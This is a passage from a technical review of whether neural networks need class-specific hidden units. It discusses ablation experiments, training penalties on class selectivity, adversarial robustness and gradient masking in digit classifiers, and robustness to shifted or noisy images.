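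Amjad and colleagues removed many units together for this reason, and their CIFAR-10 networks had plenty of redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify, but 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. They also note that in the digit network of *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing two units together often did more damage than the two single removals added together. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also attribute the disagreement between the results of single and cumulative removal to redundancy.

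Removing units in order of a score also has problems. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is especially easy to detect, the highest-scoring units may all serve that class, so removing them reveals nothing about the other classes. A score for single units can miss units that work only together. Suppose two units are each on for half the images in each of two classes, and an image belongs to the first class when exactly one of the units is on and to the second otherwise, so that neither unit alone carries any information about the class.

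Another option is to retrain the network after the removal, as *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) did for individual weights. If the network recovers, it can learn to work without the removed parts, though it may have relied on them before.

### Ablation in newer networks

Recent work on transformers, which mostly removes groups of components, suggests that redundancy varies greatly between networks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. The researchers removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5 per cent of those answers, removing any single head was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was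 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Removing heads one at a time would therefore miss far more in the first model than in the second. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied transformers trained to sort, and found that removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent, while removing them all lowered it by 43.8 per cent.

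Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, ran a small test of class-specific units in a vision transformer that processes sound. They identified units that are active for only a few classes, set them to zero, and compared the result with removing the same number of random units. Removing 22 units shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions, with small changes elsewhere. Removing 26 units shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, while removing random units had no effect. Because two classes shared each group, these units were closer to narrowly shared than to strictly class-specific. Each test removed fewer than 30 of the network's 36,864 units, leaving most of the network unexamined.

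*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found a clearer link to class in an image-classifying transformer. Removing the patterns of activity over many units that were most strongly associated with a class hurt performance on that class more than on a randomly chosen other class. In later layers, patterns based on what units contribute to the output were more class-specific than patterns based on activations alone.

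Most of these experiments use random removals as a control, which may not be a fair comparison. Zeroing a highly active unit disturbs the next layer more than zeroing a nearly silent one, regardless of what the units represent. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a stricter control for whole blocks of layers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from a disturbance of exactly the same size whose values they had shuffled among the channels. If both are equally damaging, the harm comes from the size and location of the disturbance, not from losing the information the block supplied.

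In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that mixes two types of block, the average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In the transformer DeiT-Small, real removals did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the method can detect lost information. MambaVision's blocks still contributed, because removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded far less.

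No one has applied this control to class-specific and shared units, but it would be easy in a network with one hidden layer. Removing unit $k$ subtracts $a_k v_{kj}$ from the score of each class $j$. The control would subtract the same ten numbers after shuffling them among the classes. It would show whether removing shared units does more damage because of what they represent or only because they are active more often and more strongly.

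Even with better controls, ablation cannot show whether a network would have learned equally well without class-specific units, as Leavitt and Morcos describe. It tests a network that learned with the unit in place, so every other weight has adapted to that unit. Answering the question requires changing the units' selectivity during training.

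## What happens when training suppresses or promotes class selectivity?

Ablation cannot show whether networks need to learn class-specific units, so Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to discourage or encourage class selectivity from the start of training. Moderate suppression raised accuracy in two of their four networks and lowered it only slightly in the other two. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in all four.

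### A penalty that can point either way

The training loss for an image was

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y \;-\; \alpha\,\bar S, \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} S_{lu}.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. $S_{lu}$ is the class selectivity index of unit $u$ in layer $l$, $U_l$ is the number of units in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the later layers, which have more units, from dominating.

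The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether training suppresses or promotes selectivity, and its magnitude determines how strongly. Selective units increase the loss when $\alpha$ is negative and reduce it when $\alpha$ is positive. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be class-specific.

With $\alpha = -1$, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. This penalty is small at the beginning of training, since a network that guesses evenly among 200 classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$.

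If networks need class-specific units, suppressing them should lower accuracy. If such units are only a by-product of training, accuracy should stay the same, and if they do harm, as Morcos and colleagues had suggested, it should rise.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training photographs each. They also trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They repeated each setting with 20 random starts, except for ResNet50, which had five.

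### How much selectivity can a network lose?

The table shows how test accuracy changed as the mean index fell.

| Network | Mean index without penalty | Reduction in mean index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 1.6-fold, to 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.57% to 53.60%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 3-fold, to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
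| VGG16 | 0.35 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 10-fold, to 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18 was most accurate at $\alpha = -1$, and every strength from −0.1 to −2.5 improved its accuracy. Beyond −3.5, its accuracy fell increasingly. ResNet50 gained more than 1 point of accuracy at its best setting. VGG16 lost a little accuracy even at the weakest strength, so selectivity was slightly useful for that network.

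In ResNet20, suppressing class selectivity during training reduced the mean selectivity index 20-fold, to about 0.01, but lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. A unit with an index of 0.01 is only about 2 per cent more active on the class that activates it most than on the others.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units can help separate the classes when single units do not, as in the earlier example where two units identify the class only when considered together.

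### Why did ResNet18 improve?

The gain does not necessarily mean that class-specific units were harmful. Many penalties that restrict what a network can learn improve its accuracy on new images, and Leavitt and Morcos do not compare theirs with others.

They did repeat the experiment with a different measure of selectivity,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\max} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}\right)}},$$

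where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ are the variances of the unit's activations on its top class and on the other classes. In ResNet18, $d'$ had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the index across units. Yet suppressing $d'$ did not improve accuracy, while promoting it still lowered accuracy quickly. If the gain came simply from making units worse at telling classes apart, suppressing $d'$ should have produced it too.

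Adding the same amount to all of a unit's activations lowers its selectivity index but leaves $d'$ unchanged. A penalty on the index therefore favors making units more active on every image, which doesn't remove any information about the class. The extra activity might also help training for reasons unrelated to selectivity, because a ReLU unit passes back a gradient only from images that activate it.

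Such shifts cannot explain the whole fall in selectivity, because precision, which they leave unchanged, fell along with the index. Mutual information fell too.

### Promoting selectivity

The weakest reward for selectivity, $\alpha = 0.1$, significantly lowered accuracy in ResNet18 and VGG16. At $\alpha = 0.7$, ResNet20 lost 5 points of accuracy. At $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18 classified only about 25 per cent of test images correctly.

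Dead units, which output zero on every image and can no longer learn, do not explain most of these losses. ResNet20 had many of them when the reward was strong. To remove them, Leavitt and Morcos switched to leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs and so always pass back a gradient. The dead units disappeared, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. ResNet18 had almost no dead units to begin with.

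A unit can also have a high class selectivity index because it responds to almost no images. But when ResNet20's accuracy had fallen by 5 points, most of its units still responded to over 80 per cent of images.

At most a small part of the damage comes from the reward locking each unit into the class it responds to most strongly at the start. Almost every unit changed which class it responded to most strongly at least once, and phasing the reward in over the first five epochs reduced the damage only slightly.

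At a strength of 2, suppressing selectivity in ResNet18 gave an accuracy 6 points higher than promoting it. The comparison is not quite fair, since the same strength can change the index by different amounts in the two directions. A mean index of 0.35 can fall by only 0.35 but rise by 0.65.

Leavitt and Morcos expected that promoting selectivity only in the last three layers might help, since the outputs that follow must be class-specific anyway. Accuracy dropped immediately in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. This result is compatible with the theory of cross-entropy training, in which dividing the last hidden layer among the classes is an optimal arrangement. The theory covers only how well a network fits its training images, and it doesn't imply that more division improves accuracy on new ones.

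### Did the selectivity move into combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each class detector over several units, as in the earlier example of three units that each respond to two of three digits.

| | Threes | Fives | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2B + 2C - A)/3$ | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each unit has an index of 0.33. But the combination in the last row, after we subtract its smallest value, is 1 on threes and 0 on the other digits, so its index is 1. Two similar combinations do the same for fives and for eights. The three combinations are at right angles to one another, so they are a rotated or reflected set of axes for the same activations. In such a network, the penalty would lower the index of single units without removing any selectivity from the layer as a whole.

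Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one layer's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another's. The resulting distance is zero if one set of activations is only a rotation of the other. Two networks with different random starts always differ somewhat, so the baseline was the distance between pairs of networks trained with the same penalty.

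Penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every strength in ResNet20 and at every strength except −0.1 in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty only rotated the activations, penalised networks should be no further from ordinary networks than from each other. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activations, but this check does not show that selectivity was what changed.

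In the second check, the researchers measured selectivity directly by searching each layer for the set of mutually perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity index. The directions had to be perpendicular because the search could otherwise have chosen the single most selective direction repeatedly. The researchers chose the directions using validation images and measured the index on test images.

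In both networks, the highest selectivity index found by searching over combinations of units fell as the penalty grew stronger. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single ones. The search ran for at most 3,500 steps and might have missed more selective combinations, but this alone would explain the trend only if it missed more of them in the strongly penalised networks.

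The last two convolutional layers were an exception. Their most selective directions were about equally selective at every penalty strength, so the penalty may only have spread the selectivity across units. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to the layers' closeness to the output. Selective directions are nearly unavoidable in the very last layer. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so any accurate network must have a combination of units there that favours each class.

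The effect of penalising selectivity in only some layers depended on whether they were near the input or the output. With the penalty on the first three layers, ResNet18 improved and ResNet20 hardly changed. With the penalty on the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak, while ResNet20 lost accuracy. Selectivity thus seems to matter more in late layers. Neither restricted penalty helped ResNet18 as much as penalising all its layers. The highest accuracy either reached was about 52 per cent, with the penalty on the first three layers.

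### When do class-specific units appear?

In a summary for general readers, Meta AI (2020) asked whether class selectivity drives a network's performance, as an engine propels a car, or is only related to it, as exhaust is to a car's speed. Meta AI also suggested that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without harming their performance. ResNet18 does not fit this description, because it performed better with less selectivity. Meta AI left open why networks learn selectivity that they do not need.

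Ranadive and colleagues measured the class selectivity index of every feature map in their ten ResNet-50 networks after each of 90 training epochs. The index rose sharply in all four groups of layers during the first epoch, and the rise was visible about a fifth of the way through. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly and then levelled off in the first three groups, but it stayed high in the last group.

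The final averages were about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two groups, 0.4 in the third and 0.7 in the last. ResNet18 and ResNet34 ended with nearly the same values. But in these smaller networks, only the last two groups showed the early rise, so the class-specific units in their first two groups cannot be left over from an early peak.

Researchers have proposed that the network's crude first solution is a shortcut from its early layers to its output. A ResNet's skip connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so a signal from an early layer can reach the end of the network almost unchanged. If the network is also nearly linear early in training, an early unit that roughly picks out a class can contribute to that class's score without much further processing. Later layers can then build on these crude detectors until the network learns better features.

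To test this idea, they compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between images in one layer match those in another. Early and late layers were very similar in the first epochs and much less similar afterwards. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the skip connections alone could also make the layers similar before they have learned anything. The comparison does not show that late layers use the class-specific units in early ones.

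### Suppression from the first epoch or from the fifth

Ranadive and colleagues then applied the same kind of penalty at different times, with a strength of $\alpha = -20$ and only on the first three groups of layers. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was clearly lower on both training and validation images. When it began after five epochs, the networks did almost as well as those with no penalty. They plot the accuracies without giving numbers, and most runs lasted only 20 epochs, so the effect on a fully trained network is less certain.

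Starting the penalty after just one epoch was also nearly harmless, which suggests that the first epoch is the important one. At a strength of −1, the starting time made little difference, but an early start was worse at −5 and much worse at −10 and −20. Promoting selectivity in the first epochs did not help either, even at a strength of 1.

When Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. When they kept the penalty on throughout, the network had not caught up after 60 epochs. Early suppression caused lasting harm only if it continued, which suggests a weaker conclusion than theirs that early selectivity is critical to successful training. However, the network that recovered might have gone through the same rise in selectivity later.

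The penalty may also have disrupted early training in ways that have little to do with classes. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, slightly more than the 6.9 cross-entropy of guessing among 1,000 classes. Making the activations uniform would then have reduced the loss as much as learning to classify.

Having few images per class in each batch could make this worse. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index for each batch of training images, and their ResNet18 batches held about 20 images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes. A random batch of 256 covers only about 226 classes, and nearly 90% of those have a single image. If Ranadive and colleagues also computed the index for each batch, the penalty would mostly have discouraged strong responses to individual images.

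The same penalty did little harm when it started later, so its size cannot fully explain the damage. By then the network had learned useful features, which it could keep while making its units less selective. The experiments do not show whether those first features had to be class-specific. One could test this by training networks with an equally strong penalty from the start, but computing the index for random groups of images instead of classes. If those networks did just as badly, the early harm would not be specific to class selectivity.

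### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' results mostly agree, although one concluded that selectivity is largely unnecessary and the other that it is important early in training. In both, a weak penalty on selectivity from the start of training did little or no harm, while a strong one did a lot. Leavitt and Morcos also phased their penalty in over the first five epochs, which made little difference to the effects of suppression at the strengths they tested. In the later study, networks could tolerate a much stronger penalty if they had first trained without one.

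The choice of layers, as well as the timing, probably helps explain why Ranadive and colleagues could use a strength of −20. They did not penalize the last group of layers, and the earlier study had found that suppression did more harm in late layers. Their comparison between starting times is more reliable, because the penalty covered the same layers in both cases.

The studies differ on whether suppression improves accuracy. ResNet18 was most accurate on Tiny ImageNet at a strength of −1, but the same strength made little difference to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This may be because the penalty mainly prevents overfitting, which would help less on ImageNet, with more than ten times as many training images. That is only a guess, since the studies also penalised different layers.

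Neither study tested a shallow network like the digit classifiers of Elfwing and colleagues, whose only hidden layer feeds directly into the outputs. In deep networks, suppression helped least in the layers closest to the outputs, which were also the layers where selectivity survived in combinations of units. VGG16 has a fully connected hidden layer just before its outputs, but the penalty seems to have covered only the convolutional layers. The 2-point gain in ResNet18 is therefore little reason to expect the softmax network to make fewer errors if its digits shared more hidden units.

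## Do shared units help on perturbed or unfamiliar inputs?

The selectivity experiments measured accuracy only on clean test images similar to the training images. A classifier may also have to handle blurred images, unfamiliar backgrounds, or adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. When Elfwing and colleagues tested their digit networks on adversarial examples, the large-target network did far better than the softmax network. But their attack probably failed on about half of the images for a reason unrelated to shared units.

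### One step against the digit networks

They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image $x$ to

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how a small change in each pixel affects the training error $J$. The attack moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that should raise the error. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

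At $\epsilon = 0.1$, test accuracy was 76.8 per cent for the large-target network, 42.7 per cent for the network with a target of 1, and 17.8 per cent for the softmax network. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the large-target network classified 52.94 per cent of the 10,000 images correctly, and the softmax network classified 0.58 per cent correctly. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the large-target network's accuracy was almost 50 per cent.

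Elfwing and colleagues had expected this because of the network's wider margin, which is the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score, relative to the size of the output weights. But this margin measures how far the hidden activations would have to move to change the prediction, whereas an attacker changes pixels. Rescaling a ReLU network's hidden units can widen the margin without making the network harder to fool. The large-target network has much smaller output weights than the softmax network, so part of the difference in margins may reflect only scale.

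A better estimate divides the gap by its sensitivity to the pixels:

$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{s_j - s_i}{\sum_p \left|\partial (s_j - s_i)/\partial x_p\right|},$$

where $j$ is the correct class, $i$ is a wrong one and $p$ runs over the pixels. This is the size of step that would close the gap if the network were linear, and rescaling the hidden units does not affect it.

### Why 50 per cent is too good

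At $\epsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can set every pixel of every image to the same mid-grey. A classifier has to give these identical images the same label, which is correct for at most about 11 per cent of the test set, the share of its most common digit. An accuracy near 50 per cent at this $\epsilon$ therefore shows that the attack was weak.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a similar case, a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at the same $\epsilon$, and called that figure a "tell-tale sign of gradient masking". Gradient masking means that the gradient is too small, noisy or misleading to guide an attack, even though the network may still be easy to fool. The standard work on the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences presented at a leading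 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

The large-target network's error measure offers a likely cause. Its wrong scores are mostly so far below zero that the SiLU outputs are flat there and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. If $y$ is the output for the correct class, this leaves

$$\nabla_x J \approx -\frac{T-y}{T}\,\nabla_x y.$$

When $y$ is just below the target $T$ of 2,000, the attack lowers the correct output, as intended. When $y$ is just above 2,000, the error changes sign and the attack raises the correct output, which makes misclassification less likely. Elfwing and colleagues point out that the error for the correct class can have either sign in this network, but not in a softmax network.

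On the training images, the correct scores formed a narrow peak at almost exactly 2,000. If the test images are similar, about half of them have correct scores above the target, and the attack would raise those scores instead of lowering them. This would explain why accuracy levelled off near 50 per cent. If so, the network resisted the attack on about 54 per cent of the remaining images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and on about 6 per cent at 0.25. Those rates are still higher than the softmax network's, so the large-target network may be somewhat more robust, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

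Reversing the attack with a negative $\epsilon$ would test this explanation. The step should then help the softmax network but fool the large-target network on many of the images whose correct score is above 2,000. Elfwing and colleagues' accuracy plot includes negative values of $\epsilon$, so it allows a direct check.

### Stronger attacks

The simplest fix is for the attack to maximize the highest wrong score minus the correct score, instead of the training error. Raising this difference always brings the network closer to a mistake, and the flat part of the output function no longer matters. The attack should also use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

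*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) recommends comparing one-step attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, and also uses SPSA, which does not need the network's gradient. A large gap between one-step and AutoAttack accuracy suggests masking, but some gap is normal. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), one network passed five common checks for masking, yet its accuracy was 76.81 per cent against a one-step attack, 44.83 per cent against a 40-step attack and 39.43 per cent against AutoAttack.

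One of these checks is that an attack with no limit on $\epsilon$ should always succeed. If it does not, the researcher is applying the attack incorrectly, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing all five checks does not prove a network is free of masking. The digit networks therefore need testing with PGD on the score difference, AutoAttack and at least one gradient-free attack.

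The large-target network differs from the softmax network in both margin and sharing, so even a reliable attack could not show whether shared units help. That would require comparing networks with the same target and similar margins but different amounts of sharing. Training with the selectivity penalty could produce such networks, preferably with ReLU hidden units, because the class selectivity index can be unreliable when activations are negative.

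### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the penalty to study robustness in deeper networks. They lowered or raised selectivity in ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet20, on the same datasets as before. They then tested the networks on images with corruptions such as noise or altered contrast, at five levels of severity.

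Penalizing selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5 per cent to 17 per cent at $\alpha = -2$. This was a relative gain of 26 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent on clean images. Suppressing selectivity improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption for ResNet18, 14 of 15 for ResNet50, and 14 of 19 for ResNet20. Promoting selectivity either had no effect or reduced accuracy.

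On adversarial examples, by contrast, the more selective versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50 were more accurate once the attack was strong enough to outweigh the differences in clean accuracy. This held for both the one-step method and PGD. The pattern was less consistent in ResNet20.

Random and deliberate changes might have different effects. Suppose a score is the average of $n$ units, and each unit's activation changes by $\pm\delta$. If the signs are random and independent, the changes mostly cancel and the score changes by about $\delta/\sqrt n$. If an attacker can push every unit the same way, the score changes by $\delta$. With 100 units, the random change is a tenth as large as the deliberate one. Spreading information across units therefore protects against random damage but not against a coordinated attack.

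This does not explain why low-selectivity networks did worse under attack. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the units in these networks are more consistently easy to disturb. In highly selective networks, the units' sensitivity to the pixels varied more from image to image and from unit to unit. An attacker therefore has more usable targets in a low-selectivity network, where all the units respond to most images.

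Leavitt and Morcos also measured dimensionality, the share of a layer's possible directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. Low-selectivity networks had higher dimensionality in roughly the first half of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Both kinds of perturbation changed the activations along more directions in these networks, and in early layers the increase was much larger for adversarial examples than for corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos infer that attacks exploit the extra directions that affect the decision, while corruptions mostly miss them. They did not vary dimensionality separately from selectivity, so the higher dimensionality could be just a by-product of low selectivity.

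The adversarial result is less well supported than the one for corruptions. PGD moved each pixel by only 0.0001 per step, so it would need over 600 steps to reach the maximum allowed change of 16/255. With the 40 steps used to measure dimensionality, no pixel could move by more than 0.004, or about 1/255.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking by creating adversarial examples on networks trained without the penalty and testing the other networks on them. Highly selective networks still did better when the perturbations were large, so masking is not the whole explanation. But adversarial examples made for one network tend to work less well on a network that differs from it, and strongly promoting selectivity changes a network a great deal. Running AutoAttack on each network would be a better test.

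The digit networks seemed to show that sharing helps against attacks, while this later study found that it hurts. The results may not conflict, since much of the large-target network's advantage probably comes from an attack that changed the inputs in the wrong direction. The networks also differ in depth and error measure. The later study is better evidence about sharing because it varied sharing by itself, which Elfwing and colleagues did not do.

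### Shared features in adversarial training

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found evidence in favour of sharing. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples, with or without clean ones. It often makes a network more robust at first and then less robust, even as its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

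For each class, Wei and colleagues multiplied every last-layer activation by its output weight to that class and averaged the products over adversarial versions of the test images. They measured the cosine similarity between the lists of averages for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. The total would be 90 if all ten CIFAR-10 classes relied on the same units in the same proportions, and 0 if no two classes shared any units.

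| Stage of training | Similarity total | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust epoch (108) | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch (200) | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Sharing peaked when the network was most robust, then fell along with robustness. The same decline from the most robust stage to the last appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a vision transformer. Wei and colleagues propose that a shared feature, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, also raises the score for the wrong class. Once the training error is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features specific to one class, even though the wheels still help to rule out the other eight classes.

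They support this with a model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Let $w_1$ be the weight on class-specific features and $w_2$ the weight on shared ones. Each relevant feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker can change any feature by $\epsilon$. The gap between the correct score and a given wrong score, divided by its standard deviation, is then on average

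$$\frac{(w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\epsilon)}{\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

For $\epsilon < \mu/2$, this ratio rises as $w_2$ increases from 0 to $w_1$, so using the shared features always improves robustness. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold. A second class-specific feature with the same mean and spread would improve the ratio just as much as the shared features do. The model therefore shows that discarding useful shared evidence reduces robustness, but not that shared evidence is better than class-specific evidence.

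The results from the trained networks are also inconclusive. At the last epoch, the network had little more than half as much sharing as at epoch 10 but was 5.6 points more robust, so other changes during training also affect robustness. By the end, the network was also memorising more of its training images, which could reduce both sharing and robustness.

Wei and colleagues found that adversarial training leads to more sharing than ordinary training does, at least at its most robust stage. This seems to disagree with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that adversarial training raises class selectivity. But Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity index covers the activations of all hidden layers, while Wei and colleagues' similarity total covers only the last layer and includes the output weights. Wei and colleagues also measured ordinary networks on clean images and adversarially trained ones on attacked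 images. Leavitt and Morcos trained with the same tiny PGD steps that they used for testing, so their adversarial training was probably much milder.

### When the background changes

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, studied a different kind of unfamiliar input, in which the object stays the same but its surroundings or the picture's style changes. They trained new networks to copy the internal representations of ImageNet photographs in CLIP, a family of image models pretrained on a large and varied set of captioned images. They then tested classifiers built on CLIP's representations and on the copies.

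One copy was nearly as accurate as its original on ordinary ImageNet images, at 69.85 per cent compared with 70.37. On five test sets with shifts such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, the copy averaged 31.63 per cent and the original 39.42. A larger pair differed by 12 points on the shifted sets and by less than 1 on ordinary images. Because the copies had good representations to learn from, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for a cause in how networks learn.

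Their explanation is that a class-specific unit also learns background features that are just as common in other classes. Suppose half of cat photographs and half of dog photographs are sunny. Training adds the cat images that activate a cat unit to its incoming weights and subtracts the dog images that activate it. If the unit were equally active on both, the sunlight would cancel out. If it is active on 90 per cent of cats and 10 per cent of dogs, training adds much more sunlight than it subtracts. The unit's total input then falls in a dark photograph, and it may not respond to the cat at all.

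They proved this for a two-class network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. The background features are unrelated to the label, and the object's features are enough to identify the class. After enough training, many units respond almost only to one class, and their incoming weights contain both kinds of feature. The error becomes very small on familiar backgrounds but stays large when the background features reverse sign. The same network with linear units, which are never silent, does not accumulate background features.

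Sharing a unit among several classes would not necessarily prevent this. Early in cross-entropy training, the amount of a background feature that unit $k$ absorbs is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_j p_{kj}\,(v_{kj}-\bar v_k),$$

where $p_{kj}$ is the share of class $j$'s images that activate the unit and $v_{kj}-\bar v_k$ is its centred output weight. The centred weights add up to zero, so the sum is zero if the unit is equally active on every class. But a unit that responds to five of ten classes and supports those five has a positive sum, just as a unit for one class does. The problem therefore comes from units that are silent for some classes, and class-specific units are only the most extreme case.

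To look for this in real networks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured selectivity in copies of two CLIP models. They used a version of the class selectivity index that compares a unit's mean activation on its top class with its mean over all classes. The copies were more selective than untrained networks, and their selectivity fell on shifted images, as expected if a changed background weakened the units' responses.

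But this compares the copies with untrained networks. The more important comparison is with the original CLIP models, which handled the shifts better. The closest evidence comes from an early block of one original model, where activations were denser than in its copy. This is consistent with less selective units, but a unit can be active often and still strongly prefer one class.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) shows that a change of setting can alter the activations for a class. The paper built an activation pattern from photographs of Indian roads, then measured how much the activations for other photographs differed from it. The difference was consistently larger for Turkish roads than for new photographs of Indian roads. The paper found no clear difference in activations between sleeping and standing cats. A top-ten list built from photographs from one country might therefore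 not hold in another, though the experiment did not test whether the change caused errors.

### Class-specific features under noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Beyond Interpretability*, that class-specific features can improve robustness. They pretrained ResNet18 networks without labels, training them to represent altered versions of the same image similarly. In one variant they also required the features to be non-negative, which makes each feature respond almost only to images from one class. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them after randomly changing some of the labels.

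On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with correct labels, the ordinary and class-specific features gave nearly the same accuracy, 66.8 and 66.7 per cent respectively. With 90 per cent of the labels changed, the class-specific features reached 48.1 per cent and the ordinary ones 34.4 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations using a small number of active features per image, also helped, reaching 45.9 per cent.

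Training on wrong labels tests how well the classifier learns, and a classifier with few active features per image may simply have less opportunity to memorise mistakes. But both kinds of class-specific features also improved accuracy on noisy images and under real distribution shifts after training on clean data. This appears to contradict what Leavitt and Morcos found for corrupted images.

The methods may explain the difference. Leavitt and Morcos directly rewarded selectivity in all hidden layers, which reduced accuracy even on clean images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed only the final features and lost almost no clean accuracy. Making the features non-negative also removes small negative activations, which could filter out some noise whether or not the features are class-specific. Selectivity may therefore have different effects when it arises from a suitable training method than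 when a penalty forces it on every layer.

### New classes

Hinton and colleagues' argument about chimpanzees and gorillas concerned a harder kind of unfamiliar input, a class the network has not yet learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned networks with only 10 per cent of the labelled images and found that keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points. However, the networks had been pretrained on unlabelled images from the same 100 classes, so the features had already adapted to those classes.

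The digit networks could be used to test whether shared units help with new classes. One could train softmax and large-target networks on eight digits, freeze their hidden units, and learn output weights for the other two digits from a few images of each. If they do help, networks with more sharing should need fewer images to reach the same accuracy. Repeating this for every pair of held-out digits would show whether the benefit depends on how closely the new digits resemble the old ones.

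## Are class-specific units easier to interpret than shared ones?

A hidden unit that responds only to threes is easy to label. If its only large output weight goes to the output for three, decisions are easy to trace too. When each digit has its own units, someone asking why the network chose three can look at only the units for three and perhaps those for the runner-up. If the digits share units, they have to check every active unit and compare its support for three with its support for the other nine digits.

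However, saying "the network chose car because its car units were active" may add little to "the network chose car". The units might detect wheels, windscreens or the road under the car, and any of these would give a unit a class selectivity index of 1 if it appeared in no other class. If a wheel unit is active for cars, trucks and buses, knowing what it detects helps to explain how the network classifies all three and why it confuses them.

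In PIP-Net, an earlier image classifier, each feature connects to very few classes or only one. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) argue in *QPM* that such features simply detect the class, so PIP-Net's explanations represent classes "with themselves". But sharing units between classes only helps if the classes have something recognisable in common. For example, a unit for zebras and teapots would be no easier to explain than a unit for cars.

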